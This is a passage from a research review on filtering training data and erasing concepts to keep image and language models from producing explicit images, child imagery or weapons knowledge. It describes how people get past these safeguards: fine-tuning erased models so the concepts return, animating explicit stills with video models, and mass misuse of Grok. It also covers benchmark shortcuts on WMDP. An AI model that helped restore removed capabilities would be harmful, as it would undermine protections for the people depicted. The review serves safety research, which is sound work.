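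Neither account is strong. Maier's company hosts a lot of adult content and insists that such content improves the models, so he had an interest in blaming filters. Kamachee and colleagues' reasoning is circular, because they infer SDXL's training data from how people used the model and then count SDXL as evidence that training data affects usage. If Maier is right, SDXL was a filtered model that people used for explicit images more than any other version, and the history would count against filtering. Unless Stability AI discloses what it trained SDXL on, SDXL can't support either side.

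### Stable Diffusion 3 and the woman on the grass

People argued about anatomy again when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on June 12, 2024. Users asked for a woman lying on grass and got images of tangled limbs. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) quotes one user who was getting "one decent image out of 20 generations". The model was good at rendering written words, however, which earlier generators had usually garbled.

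No one has shown that a nudity filter distorted the bodies, although some users blamed one. Esser and colleagues reported using detection models to filter out explicit content before training, but they gave no threshold. The reporter for 404 Media wrote of the filter theory, "I don't know if that's the case," and got no reply from Stability AI. Techzine also called the theory speculation.

Version 2 gives the users' theory some support, because the company itself had blamed the filter for a similar but milder problem in that model. But Stable Diffusion 3 also had a new network design, with separate weights for text and images, and a new way of adding and removing noise, and a program had written half of its training captions. Any of these changes, or a mistake in training, could have made the model worse at drawing bodies.

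In informal trials, users posting online also found that adding explicit terms to the negative prompt, which lists what a picture should not contain, seemed to improve the results. Those terms evidently still had some effect on the network, which is a little surprising if it had never trained on anything explicit. But the effect could have come from the text encoders, which other developers had trained separately.

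The problem did not show up in benchmark scores. In the paper by Esser and colleagues, a version about the size of Medium, with two billion parameters, scored 0.62 on GenEval, compared with 0.55 for SDXL. The released model may have differed from the one they tested, but anyone who had looked only at these scores would have expected Medium to generate better images than SDXL.

Stability AI released version 3.5 that October. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reported that the company announced it with a picture of a woman lying on grass. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, Stability AI acknowledged that the earlier Medium model "didn't fully meet our standards" but didn't explain why. The company had changed the new Medium model's design and training methods, and NVIDIA lists the Large model's dataset details as undisclosed. The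 improvement in how 3.5 draws bodies could therefore come from a looser filter, a better network or both.

### The counts on Civitai

Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images made with each generation of Stable Diffusion, using the terms "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". They also counted derivatives, which are versions of a model that users have fine-tuned and shared, and calculated the ratio of explicit derivatives to harmless ones. The last column shows the number of harmless derivatives, which is the number of explicit ones divided by this ratio.

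| Model | Hits for explicit images | Explicit derivatives | Explicit-to-harmless ratio | Harmless derivatives (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 179,345+ | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 300,000+ | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The image searches returned at least 1,400 times as many hits for version 1.x as for 2.x. Civitai displays no more than 100,000 results per search, so the true count for 1.x is higher. Judging by the SDXL figure, all three SDXL searches probably reached the limit. If so, the table understates SDXL by an unknown amount. A single picture may also match more than one term.

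The counts of derivatives are more informative because they come with a comparison to harmless use. Between 1.x and 2.x, the number of explicit derivatives fell by a factor of about 199. The number of harmless derivatives fell by a factor of about 81. Only the remaining factor of 2.45 (0.49 divided by 0.20) reflects a shift away from explicit use among the people who adopted the model:

199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

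Most of the drop in the raw count of explicit derivatives therefore reflects how few people adopted version 2.x for any purpose. If 2.x had attracted as many harmless derivatives as 1.x and kept its ratio of 0.20, it would have about 15,100 explicit derivatives instead of 186. That would still be 59% fewer than 1.x has, a worthwhile reduction but much smaller than the drop in the raw count.

The filter may have caused the low adoption. A Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content", and poor anatomy would have put off other people. If so, the filter caused nearly all of the fall in explicit derivatives, but it also caused the loss of almost 99% of the harmless ones, a serious drawback for a developer. Users may instead have left because their favorite prompts worked less well with the new encoder, in which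 case the filter caused much less of both declines.

The figures also combine versions 2.0 and 2.1, so the low counts don't measure the effect of the strict filter alone. Version 2.1 was trained partly on data filtered at the far looser threshold of 0.98, yet people made very little explicit material with either version. Perhaps the additional training taught version 2.1 little about nudity, or perhaps the backlash had already given it a bad reputation.

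They also don't show how hard it is to undo the filter. Someone who wanted explicit pictures in 2023 could keep using version 1.5, so there was little reason to retrain version 2. The 186 explicit derivatives suggest that some people tried, but don't show how long it took or how good the results were. Laboratory tests, some of which use Stable Diffusion 2 as a baseline, can measure the difficulty more directly.

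Kamachee and colleagues also use explicit content in general as a stand-in for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because searching for those images directly would be legally and ethically hazardous. Some explicit content is consensual and some is cartoons, so a difference in total explicit content doesn't necessarily mean an equal difference in nonconsensual images.

SD3 can't settle the matter, because Civitai banned it within a week of release. Maier objected to the licence, which he feared would give Stability AI power over any model trained on images SD3 generated. A search for explicit derivatives of SD3 would therefore have found few, regardless of its training data.

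### Video generators and the case of Wan

By 2025 the same questions had arisen for video. Kamachee and colleagues measured how much of the explicit and harmless material on several sites came from each of ten popular families of open-weight video generators. They divided each family's share of the explicit material by its share of the harmless material, so a ratio above 1 means that the family has a larger share of the explicit material. They also checked the developers' technical reports for any mention of data filtering and emailed the developers to ask about it.

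| Model | What the developer disclosed about filtering | Reddit search hits | Models on Civitai and an archive of it | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| CogVideoX | An unspecified filter | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Nothing | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | Nothing | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | Nothing | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
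| Mochi 1 | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | No data |

The Chinese company Alibaba reported that it had scored all of the training data for its Wan 2.x models for explicit content and filtered it accordingly. Yet Wan accounts for 94.08% of the explicit videos that the researchers found on Civitai across these models. It also accounts for 90.62% of the harmless ones, so its large share of explicit videos there mainly reflects its large share of all videos. On Reddit, Wan is overrepresented among explicit search hits, with 40.08% of them compared with 15.79% of harmless ones.

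Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Alibaba's filter "appears not to have been a strong safeguard". They asked the company for details and got no reply. Alibaba's description fits a threshold of 0.1 or a much looser one of 0.98, and the two would leave very different amounts of nudity in the data. The filter may have missed a lot. Or it may have worked, and users may have later trained the model to produce what the filter had removed, since Civitai hosts thousands of small add-on sets of weights that specialize video generators for explicit content.

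Users can also get around a filter by making an explicit image with an older model and animating it with one of the many video generators that accept still pictures. The video model then needs to know less about nudity itself. Similarly, the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts removed from their training data when the prompt supplied them.

The rest of the table gives little support for a simple link between filtering and use. Mochi 1 has very low ratios although its developer disclosed no filtering. The ratio for LTX-Video is 0.04 on Reddit but 2.33 among models on Civitai, more than fifty times higher. Such large differences suggest that each community's habits, and the small numbers behind some of the shares, affect the ratios at least as much as training data does. Some developers may also have filtered their data without disclosing it.

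### Whether one unfiltered model makes other filters pointless

A developer might doubt that filtering a new model does any good when people can already download Wan or Stable Diffusion 1.5. The filter would annoy honest users, and anyone with bad intentions would use another model. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. The history of Stable Diffusion 2 gives it some support, since its users had an unfiltered alternative and apparently went back to it.

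Kamachee and colleagues reply that extra effort or inconvenience reduces harm even when it doesn't stop determined people. Many of those who make sexual images of real people are teenagers with little technical skill, and some of them will give up if the first tool they try doesn't work. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with piracy, citing research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although the pirated copies were still online.

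The comparison with piracy supports part of their case better than the rest. Search engines made existing copies harder to find, whereas training a new model on filtered data leaves the old models just as easy to find. Removing unfiltered models from hosting sites is a closer equivalent. The Stanford Internet Observatory urged sites to do this with an older version of Stable Diffusion, according to Fortune. But removal has limits too. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months.

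Stronger evidence that friction deters misuse comes from a model whose weights are private. In late December 2025, people began using the image editor in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual pictures of others without consent. It produced up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour. Open tools for the same purpose had been available for three years, but many people seem to have started only when a mainstream product made it easy. Publicity probably drew in some of them too.

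If friction matters this much, the value of a filter depends on how good the unfiltered alternatives are. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was close enough in quality to version 2 that its users gave up little by staying with it. If the filtered model were much better, they would find it harder to choose between quality and explicit content. But the filter would lose much of its value as soon as another developer released an equally good unfiltered model. For video, this makes Wan a serious problem, because it is already the most popular of these models on Civitai for harmless work.

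Kamachee and colleagues add that early releases have lasting effects even when developers are more careful later, because communities build their tools and habits around whatever comes first. LAION published a cleaned version of its dataset in August 2024, but people still commonly use Stable Diffusion models trained on the original.

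## Controlled experiments on image models

Researchers can isolate a filter's effect by training one model on filtered data and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. Versions of Stable Diffusion don't allow this comparison because Stability AI changed several things at once between them. OpenAI ran the comparison in 2022, while preparing DALL-E 2, and found that its filter had also changed how often the model drew women.

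### How OpenAI built its filters

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company filtered graphic violence and sexual content out of a dataset of hundreds of millions of captioned images. For each category, staff wrote a definition, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a classifier on them. They then improved the classifier with active learning, using its output to help choose which images people would label next.

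To reduce false alarms, the team set the threshold so low that the classifier flagged nearly all harmful images and many harmless ones, and people labelled what it flagged. This gave the classifier many examples of harmless images it had wrongly flagged, but it could not reveal the harmful images it was missing. To find those, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful images they tended to miss. The team then searched the unlabelled data for similar-looking images for people to label.

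OpenAI chose a final threshold that favored recall over precision, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something new than to make it forget. Mostaque later gave the same reason for Stable Diffusion 2. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. When asked for explicit or violent pictures, the copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and less violent ones. The company gave no figure for the reduction and didn't report trying to reverse it by fine-tuning, though that test mattered less for a model whose weights it was keeping private.

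OpenAI compared another pair of models, trained with and without near-duplicate images. Removing the near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter, yet human judges slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset. So the damage from a filter probably depends more on which images it removes than on how many.

### Fewer women, and a correction

The unfiltered copy of GLIDE generated more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and the filtered copy generated almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The captions supported the general finding that filtering increased the bias toward men, since it had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

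OpenAI corrected this by making some of the remaining images count for more in training. Let p_all(x) be how common an image x is in the full dataset, and p_kept(x) how common it is in the filtered one. Multiplying the loss on each image by

w(x) = p_all(x) / p_kept(x)

makes the filtered data imitate the full data, because p_kept(x) × w(x) = p_all(x). Nobody can calculate how common a particular photograph is, but a classifier can estimate the ratio. The team drew equal numbers of images from the two datasets and trained a classifier to guess which one each image came from. By Bayes' rule, an ideal guess would be

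P(unfiltered | x) = p_all(x) / (p_all(x) + p_kept(x)).

The probability of "filtered" has the same denominator, with p_kept(x) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

In OpenAI's toy example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Dogs fall from half of the data to a third, so each remaining dog gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. Cats rise to two thirds, so each remaining cat gets a weight of 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

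The method only works if the classifier is fairly inaccurate. If the classifier learned exactly what the filter removes, it would give every surviving image the same weight, and reweighting would have no effect. After a 5% cut, for example, each surviving image is more common in the filtered data by a factor of 1/0.95, so each would get a weight of 0.95. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier that could pick up broad categories but not predict the filter's decision on a single image.

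After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values, and the gap between the changes in their frequencies shrank from eight percentage points to two. A version of the model fine-tuned with these weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts. But reweighting can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed completely. It also gives the most influence to images that resemble the removed ones, which may include explicit images that the filter missed. OpenAI did not report whether the reweighted model generated more nudity.

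For its next model, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for particular subcategories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. The private model also had refusals, blocklists and a classifier on its output, so the training filter no longer had to catch everything.

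### A model that had never seen people

OpenAI had used a much broader filter in 2021 on the training data for a small version of GLIDE that it was considering for open release. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues report in *GLIDE* (2021) that they removed pictures of people, as well as many violent images and hate symbols, which left about 67 million captioned pictures out of several hundred million. When the team tried to misuse the resulting model, they could not get it to draw a recognizable human.

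They also trained a model of the same size, with the same settings, on the full dataset. Both models often produced realistic pictures, but the unfiltered one was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, because the team was checking whether their largest model had been worth training, not measuring the effect of filtering. The comparison also can't separate the effect of removing images of people from the effect of removing most of the data. Still, a hedgehog with a calculator has no obvious connection with people or violence, so a very broad filter may reduce abilities its designers never thought about.

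The filtered model was less safe when combined with CLIP, a separate network that scores how well a picture fits a caption. The team put the model into a public program that uses CLIP to steer the image as it forms. With a CLIP trained on unfiltered data, the pair produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP produced such images about as well with an unrelated public image model, so the filtered model had probably contributed little. A system can therefore still get unwanted knowledge from one component when the training data for another has been filtered.

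### Removing children from the training data

Child-safety organizations have recommended keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult content, because an image generator may combine what it has learned about children and about nudity. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025, accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They removed images of children rather than images of nudity because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

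Nobody can legally or ethically run such a test on abuse material, so the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, which also requires a model to combine two concepts. They removed images of children from the training data, kept images of glasses, and measured how hard it was to get the model to generate a child wearing glasses.

Pictures of children were hard to detect. The team compared more than 20 automatic methods, and the best had a recall of about 94%. On CC3M, a dataset of 2.3 million web images, it removed 27.2% of all pictures, although only about 7% showed children. It removed roughly three harmless pictures for each picture of a child, and missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. On LAION-Face, a set of 34 million images containing human faces, it missed about 519,000. At the same recall, a dataset of billions of images would retain millions of pictures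 of children.

The researchers then trained image networks from scratch on each dataset, with and without the filter, keeping the starting weights, settings, order of the data and random noise the same. Recruited raters judged whether each picture showed a child with glasses. To express difficulty as a number of attempts, the team used the rate r at which a single attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

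1 − (1 − r)^n,

and they reported the smallest n that brings this to 95%. Filtering lowered the success rate, and the children in the pictures looked several years older, but 12 attempts or fewer were enough for every filtered model. Further training of the filtered models removed almost all of the added difficulty.

The missed pictures may explain some of this, so the team also tested a case of perfect filtering, using a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. No prompt they tried produced it. After brief fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. The character's name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped, but a model that learned the character under a scrambled name did almost as well, with 85.

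This result fits poorly with the hypothesis that missing knowledge is much harder to restore than suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found substantial resistance to such restoration in language models filtered for dangerous biology. The difference may come from what the attacker has to teach. A cartoon cat is a single appearance, and the model had already learned about cats and cartoons, whereas a virology exam covers many separate facts. If so, filtering may be better suited to technical knowledge than to pictures.

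Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data give limited protection to models with private weights and none to open-weight models. Kamachee and colleagues cite this study but still think that filtering makes misuse harder, because users must first add the missing ability. They are thinking of casual users, while Creţu and colleagues expect people who seek abuse material to be highly motivated and to share tools. Both could be right, since a small barrier could be worth having against casual users even if it is of little use against motivated ones.

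The filter also affected harmless pictures. An overall measure of image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so the team examined particular prompts. On LAION-Face, the filtered model was worse at drawing a playground, probably because the faces in pictures of playgrounds are usually children's. When the prompt was "mother", the filtered models drew older women. On LAION-Face, they also drew mothers and women more often as paintings or in other artificial styles.

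A more precise filter did not solve this. It corrected the age of the mothers and the style of the women on LAION-Face, but it caused new problems with playgrounds and mothers on CC3M. It was unclear from the complaints about anatomy in Stable Diffusion 2 whether false positives caused the loss or whether it was unavoidable. In these experiments, at least part of the loss seems unavoidable, because correctly removing a picture of a child often also removes a picture of a mother or a swing. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make playgrounds easier to draw, since more pictures of them would survive filtering, but they expect the models to still portray mothers with some distortion.

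### Erasing a concept after training

Retraining an image generator on filtered data takes a lot of computing. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) puts the figure for Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours. Its alternative, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), fine-tunes a trained model for 1,000 steps and needs no images, only the name of the concept to remove.

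ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and asks it for two predictions of the noise in a picture, one with the prompt "nudity" and one with no prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the word pushes the picture. ESD then trains the model to go the other way:

new prediction = prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with "nudity" − prediction without prompt).

η sets the strength of the erasure. Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method, uses similar arithmetic during image generation but does not change the model's weights, so anyone who has downloaded the model can turn the method off.

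The team compared these approaches on 4,703 prompts from a public benchmark of inappropriate requests, many of which don't mention anything explicit. Their nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from the filtered version 2.0 (48% fewer) and 134 from a model treated with the erasure method ESD (83% fewer). ESD also did better than Safe Latent Diffusion, although the team more cautiously describe the three approaches as "on par" in their abstract.

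The comparison is useful but not controlled, because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder. The detector makes errors too. Gandikota and colleagues checked its results by hand and found many false alarms for male genitalia. Their check showed that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion had removed male genitalia completely and that version 2.0 had reduced them by 60%. Zheng and Yeh ran the same detector on 4,703 pictures from version 1.4 in *IMMA* (2023) and found nudity in only 351. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the totals.

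The team also measured image quality, using 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Their metric was FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). The original model scored 14.50 and the ESD version 13.68, perhaps because COCO contains no nudity. Safe Latent Diffusion scored 16.90 at a medium setting and 18.76 at its strongest. The team did not include version 2.0, the filtered model, in this test, so the experiment measures how much nudity that model still draws but not how much quality it lost.

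Stronger erasure did more damage to the model's ability to generate ordinary objects, such as a church or a golf ball, as measured by whether an image classifier could recognize them.

| Strength of erasure (η) | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Removing the last four percentage points of nudity therefore lowered accuracy by another 20 points. Erasing whole objects was also imprecise. Across ten objects, average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object, but it also fell to 63.2% on the other nine.

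### How erased concepts return

Later experiments contradict Gandikota and colleagues' claim that users could not circumvent their method, ESD, even with access to the weights. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) used ESD to erase Van Gogh's style from a model, then fine-tuned it on 20 pictures in that style. By step 100, the model had recovered the style and could apply it to new subjects, such as a cat. They concluded that an erased model is essentially no harder for an attacker to fine-tune than the original.

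Erased content can return without an attack on the model. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned erased models on pictures of Pokémon and then counted how often the models produced explicit images. For both the erasure and the fine-tuning, they changed either all of the model's weights or only a small add-on set.

| Erasure, then fine-tuning | Explicit images before fine-tuning | After |
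|---|---|---|
| All weights, then all weights | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| All weights, then an add-on | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| An add-on, then an add-on | 3.9% | 20.0% |

Nudity did not increase in every model, but the model that had looked safest after erasure ended up worst. Nudity returned in the early training steps, before the pictures had taken on the Pokémon style, which suggests that the model first moved back toward its original state and only then learned something new. The researchers also subtracted the add-on that the model had learned from Pokémon. This reduced nudity, so the add-on had apparently been cancelling the erasure as well as producing the cartoon style.

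Something similar happened with FLUX.1, a newer open-weight generator whose safety training is undisclosed. When prompts asked for an artist's signature, only 3% of its pictures had one. After fine-tuning on Pokémon images without signatures, 25% did. The model can't have learned signatures from those images, so it must have learned them before fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues propose keeping the erasure in a separate add-on that is detached during fine-tuning and reattached afterwards. This would help an honest user who wants a safe model in a new style, but someone who wants nudity can leave the add-on off. Fine-tuning should be less likely to accidentally restore nudity in a filtered model, which would have learned about it only from pictures the filter missed. This is a prediction, since Kim and colleagues did not test a filtered model.

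He, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* that edits to image models generally don't survive fine-tuning, even on unrelated pictures. Some of their evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. In one test, they edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to balance the sexes in pictures of six professions. Editing moved the average gender ratio from 0.77 to 0.55, where 0.50 appears to mean balance. Full fine-tuning moved it back only to 0.61, so most of the correction survived. For teachers, editing moved the ratio from 0.56 to 0.53, and one kind of fine-tuning then moved it further from the original, to 0.24.

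The average change per profession was 0.115 for three of the four kinds of fine-tuning and 0.057 for the fourth. If each ratio comes from 30 pictures, the number He and colleagues give for their gender bias tests, chance alone would produce an average change of about 0.10. Their result fits the idea that edits are fragile, but the nudity experiments are better evidence.

### Making a model resist retraining

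Immunization aims to make a model resist malicious fine-tuning before an attacker obtains it. Zheng and Yeh's method, IMMA, simulates the attack during training and searches for weights from which the attack makes little progress. They tested it on objects that ESD had erased from the model. The figures below show how often a classifier recognized each of six such objects in the model's pictures.

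| Erased object | After erasure | After retraining, without IMMA | After retraining, with IMMA | Other objects, without IMMA | Other objects, with IMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pump | 0.0% | 63.4% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 39.8% |
| Garbage truck | 3.0% | 40.8% | 7.6% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Golf ball | 0.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| English springer | 0.4% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 67.2% | 49.6% |
| Chain saw | 0.0% | 15.2% | 0.8% | 79.3% | 52.5% |
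| Cassette player | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 72.0% | 46.4% |

*IMMA* therefore prevented nearly all of the relearning, but it also lowered accuracy on other objects from about 67% to 42%, averaged over these six cases. This drop was in addition to the damage from the erasure itself.

GIFT, the method of Abdalla and colleagues, aims to lose less of the model's useful capability. It alternates between training Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally on safe pictures and training it to make worse predictions on harmful ones. The second step also pushes the model's internal activations for harmful pictures toward random noise, much as RMU does in language models. The researchers change the activations because a model can produce poor outputs while its inner layers still hold the harmful information, which fine-tuning could then reconnect to the outputs.

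Researchers immunized an image model against explicit images and then fine-tuned it on different explicit images. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, it still produced noise or failed pictures when asked for explicit content, and it could still learn a harmless subject. A model treated with ESD alone quickly regained the ability to produce explicit images. The reported results end at 2,500 steps, so the protection may last longer or fail soon after. The evidence at those points is sample pictures for a single concept.

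GIFT was less durable against an artist's style, blocking Van Gogh's completely only until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce the pictures used in the attack, though it still couldn't paint a cat in his style when asked. The team also notes that immunization may harm safe pictures that look similar to unsafe ones, and that they have not tried protecting against several concepts at once.

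One of their results is hard to reconcile with the Pokémon experiments. After immunizing the model, they fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains, and its resistance to explicit content seemed to improve. Kim and colleagues had found that harmless training usually weakens erasure. Immunized models may behave differently, or one bland prompt may be a much gentler test than hundreds of varied cartoons. Abdalla and colleagues leave the question to later work.

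The GIFT experiments compared it with erasure, IMMA and an unprotected model, but not with a model trained on filtered data. Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned models trained on filtered data, but did not put an erased or immunized model through the same attack. Their filter removed images of children, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to teach nudity to a model that has hardly seen any. Kamachee and colleagues describe the effect of filtering on resistance to harmful fine-tuning as "not yet fully understood" in diffusion models. A direct test would need two models trained from scratch, one with explicit images and one without, and an immunized copy of the unfiltered model. Researchers would fine-tune all three on the same explicit images, then compare how long each took to learn to produce such images and how well it still drew clothed people.

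## Language models pretrained without text on dangerous biology and weapons

In August 2025, two teams published results from language models that they had trained from scratch with and without text about weapons. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tested the models straight after training. O'Brien and colleagues removed only text on dangerous biology, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models. In both studies, filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subjects. In the second, filtering also withstood far more retraining than circuit breaking did, although the retraining used little compute. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison by putting filtered and immunized image models through the same attack.

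### A third of a small margin

Chen and colleagues describe their models only as medium-sized. They measured harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, on which random guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Their headline result, a 33% reduction, is the share of the above-chance score that disappeared:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

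In absolute terms, the filtered model gave 29 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions. A rough calculation shows how little knowledge was at stake. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options. If it knows a share k of the answers, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4.

On this assumption, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered one about 8%. The assumption ignores partial knowledge, which real models also have. The unfiltered model also did badly on the test, so the experiment can't show what the same filter would do to a model that gets most of the questions right.

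The drop is probably not due to chance. Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points, and if those margins are standard errors, the 2.9-point difference is about five times its standard error. The estimated reduction is 33%, but under the same assumption the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%.

To measure what else the model had lost, the team used chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, as well as MMLU as a whole and a test of mathematics. For prose and computer code they used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and gets lower as a model predicts text better. They turned it into a score with

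score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity),

so a filter that raised perplexity by 3% would score 0.97.

None of these abilities fell significantly at the threshold they selected. When they varied the threshold, the chosen filter did not appear to harm performance on prose, code, MMLU or the chemistry and biology questions. Performance in mathematics improved at some thresholds and worsened at others, which looks like noise. They had compared their candidate filters on chemistry and biology because an overly aggressive filter harmed performance most in those subjects.

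A finding of "no significant drop" does not rule out a small drop, and the intended drop on WMDP is itself under three points. A test of 400 questions has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so it could easily miss a drop of that size in biology.

### Passing WMDP without reading the questions

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, a problem that affects any study using the benchmark. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored well below that, though the two teams may not have used the same selection of questions.

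The team then gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. The team dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" multiple-choice test.

They also built a cloze version, in which the model is never shown the options side by side. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each option after the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. They excluded questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

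The dropped questions were not all empty tricks, as the scores of the team's own models show.

| Model | All questions | Dropped questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering out biology lowered scores on the dropped questions by 17 to 24 points, which suggests that at least some of them require knowledge of biology. One is about the function of an influenza enzyme. A virologist could probably pick the right answer without seeing the question, because only one option describes what such an enzyme does. The robust test is therefore cleaner than the original but leaves out some real knowledge.

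### What the filtered models no longer knew

The team trained the models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in the final annealing stage. Each model took about five days to train on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. The team did not scale up the training runs further because the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the original WMDP biology test, and they spent the rest of their budget on filtered versions. They had also added extra scientific text during annealing to raise that score, so that there would be some knowledge for the filters to remove.

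EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, lists scores for 15 of the 18 models on the download page for its unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Five of those models are shown below. The weak filter differs from the strong one only during annealing, when it uses the classifier to check what the blocklist flags. The last two rows show unfiltered models that the team treated with circuit breaking. For the final row, the team added latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out unwanted knowledge and trains the model to suppress it anyway.

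| Model | WMDP, robust | WMDP, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% | 76.5% | 45.8% | 50.5% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 76.2% | 51.9% | 54.9% |

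On the cloze test, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance, and the weak filter removed 84% of the above-chance score. On the robust multiple-choice test, the strong filter removed only 42% of the above-chance score and the weak filter 50%. The claim that filtering reduces dangerous knowledge to near chance therefore depends on the cloze test.

The cloze test evidently misses knowledge that a model can use when it sees the answer options, so a score at chance does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, scores 52% on the robust questions, well above the team's unfiltered model, but only 36% on the cloze test, about the same as the unfiltered model.

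The weak filter did slightly better than the strong one on the robust questions, which is also odd because it removed less. Chance is the most likely explanation. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model for each filter, and the scores they report for the same model differ by up to 0.7 points between tables.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving the model with little practice at multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, using the blocklist to remove the biology first. Both models improved on the robust questions by about two points, so the gap of nearly 10 points remained. This is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge and not just practice.

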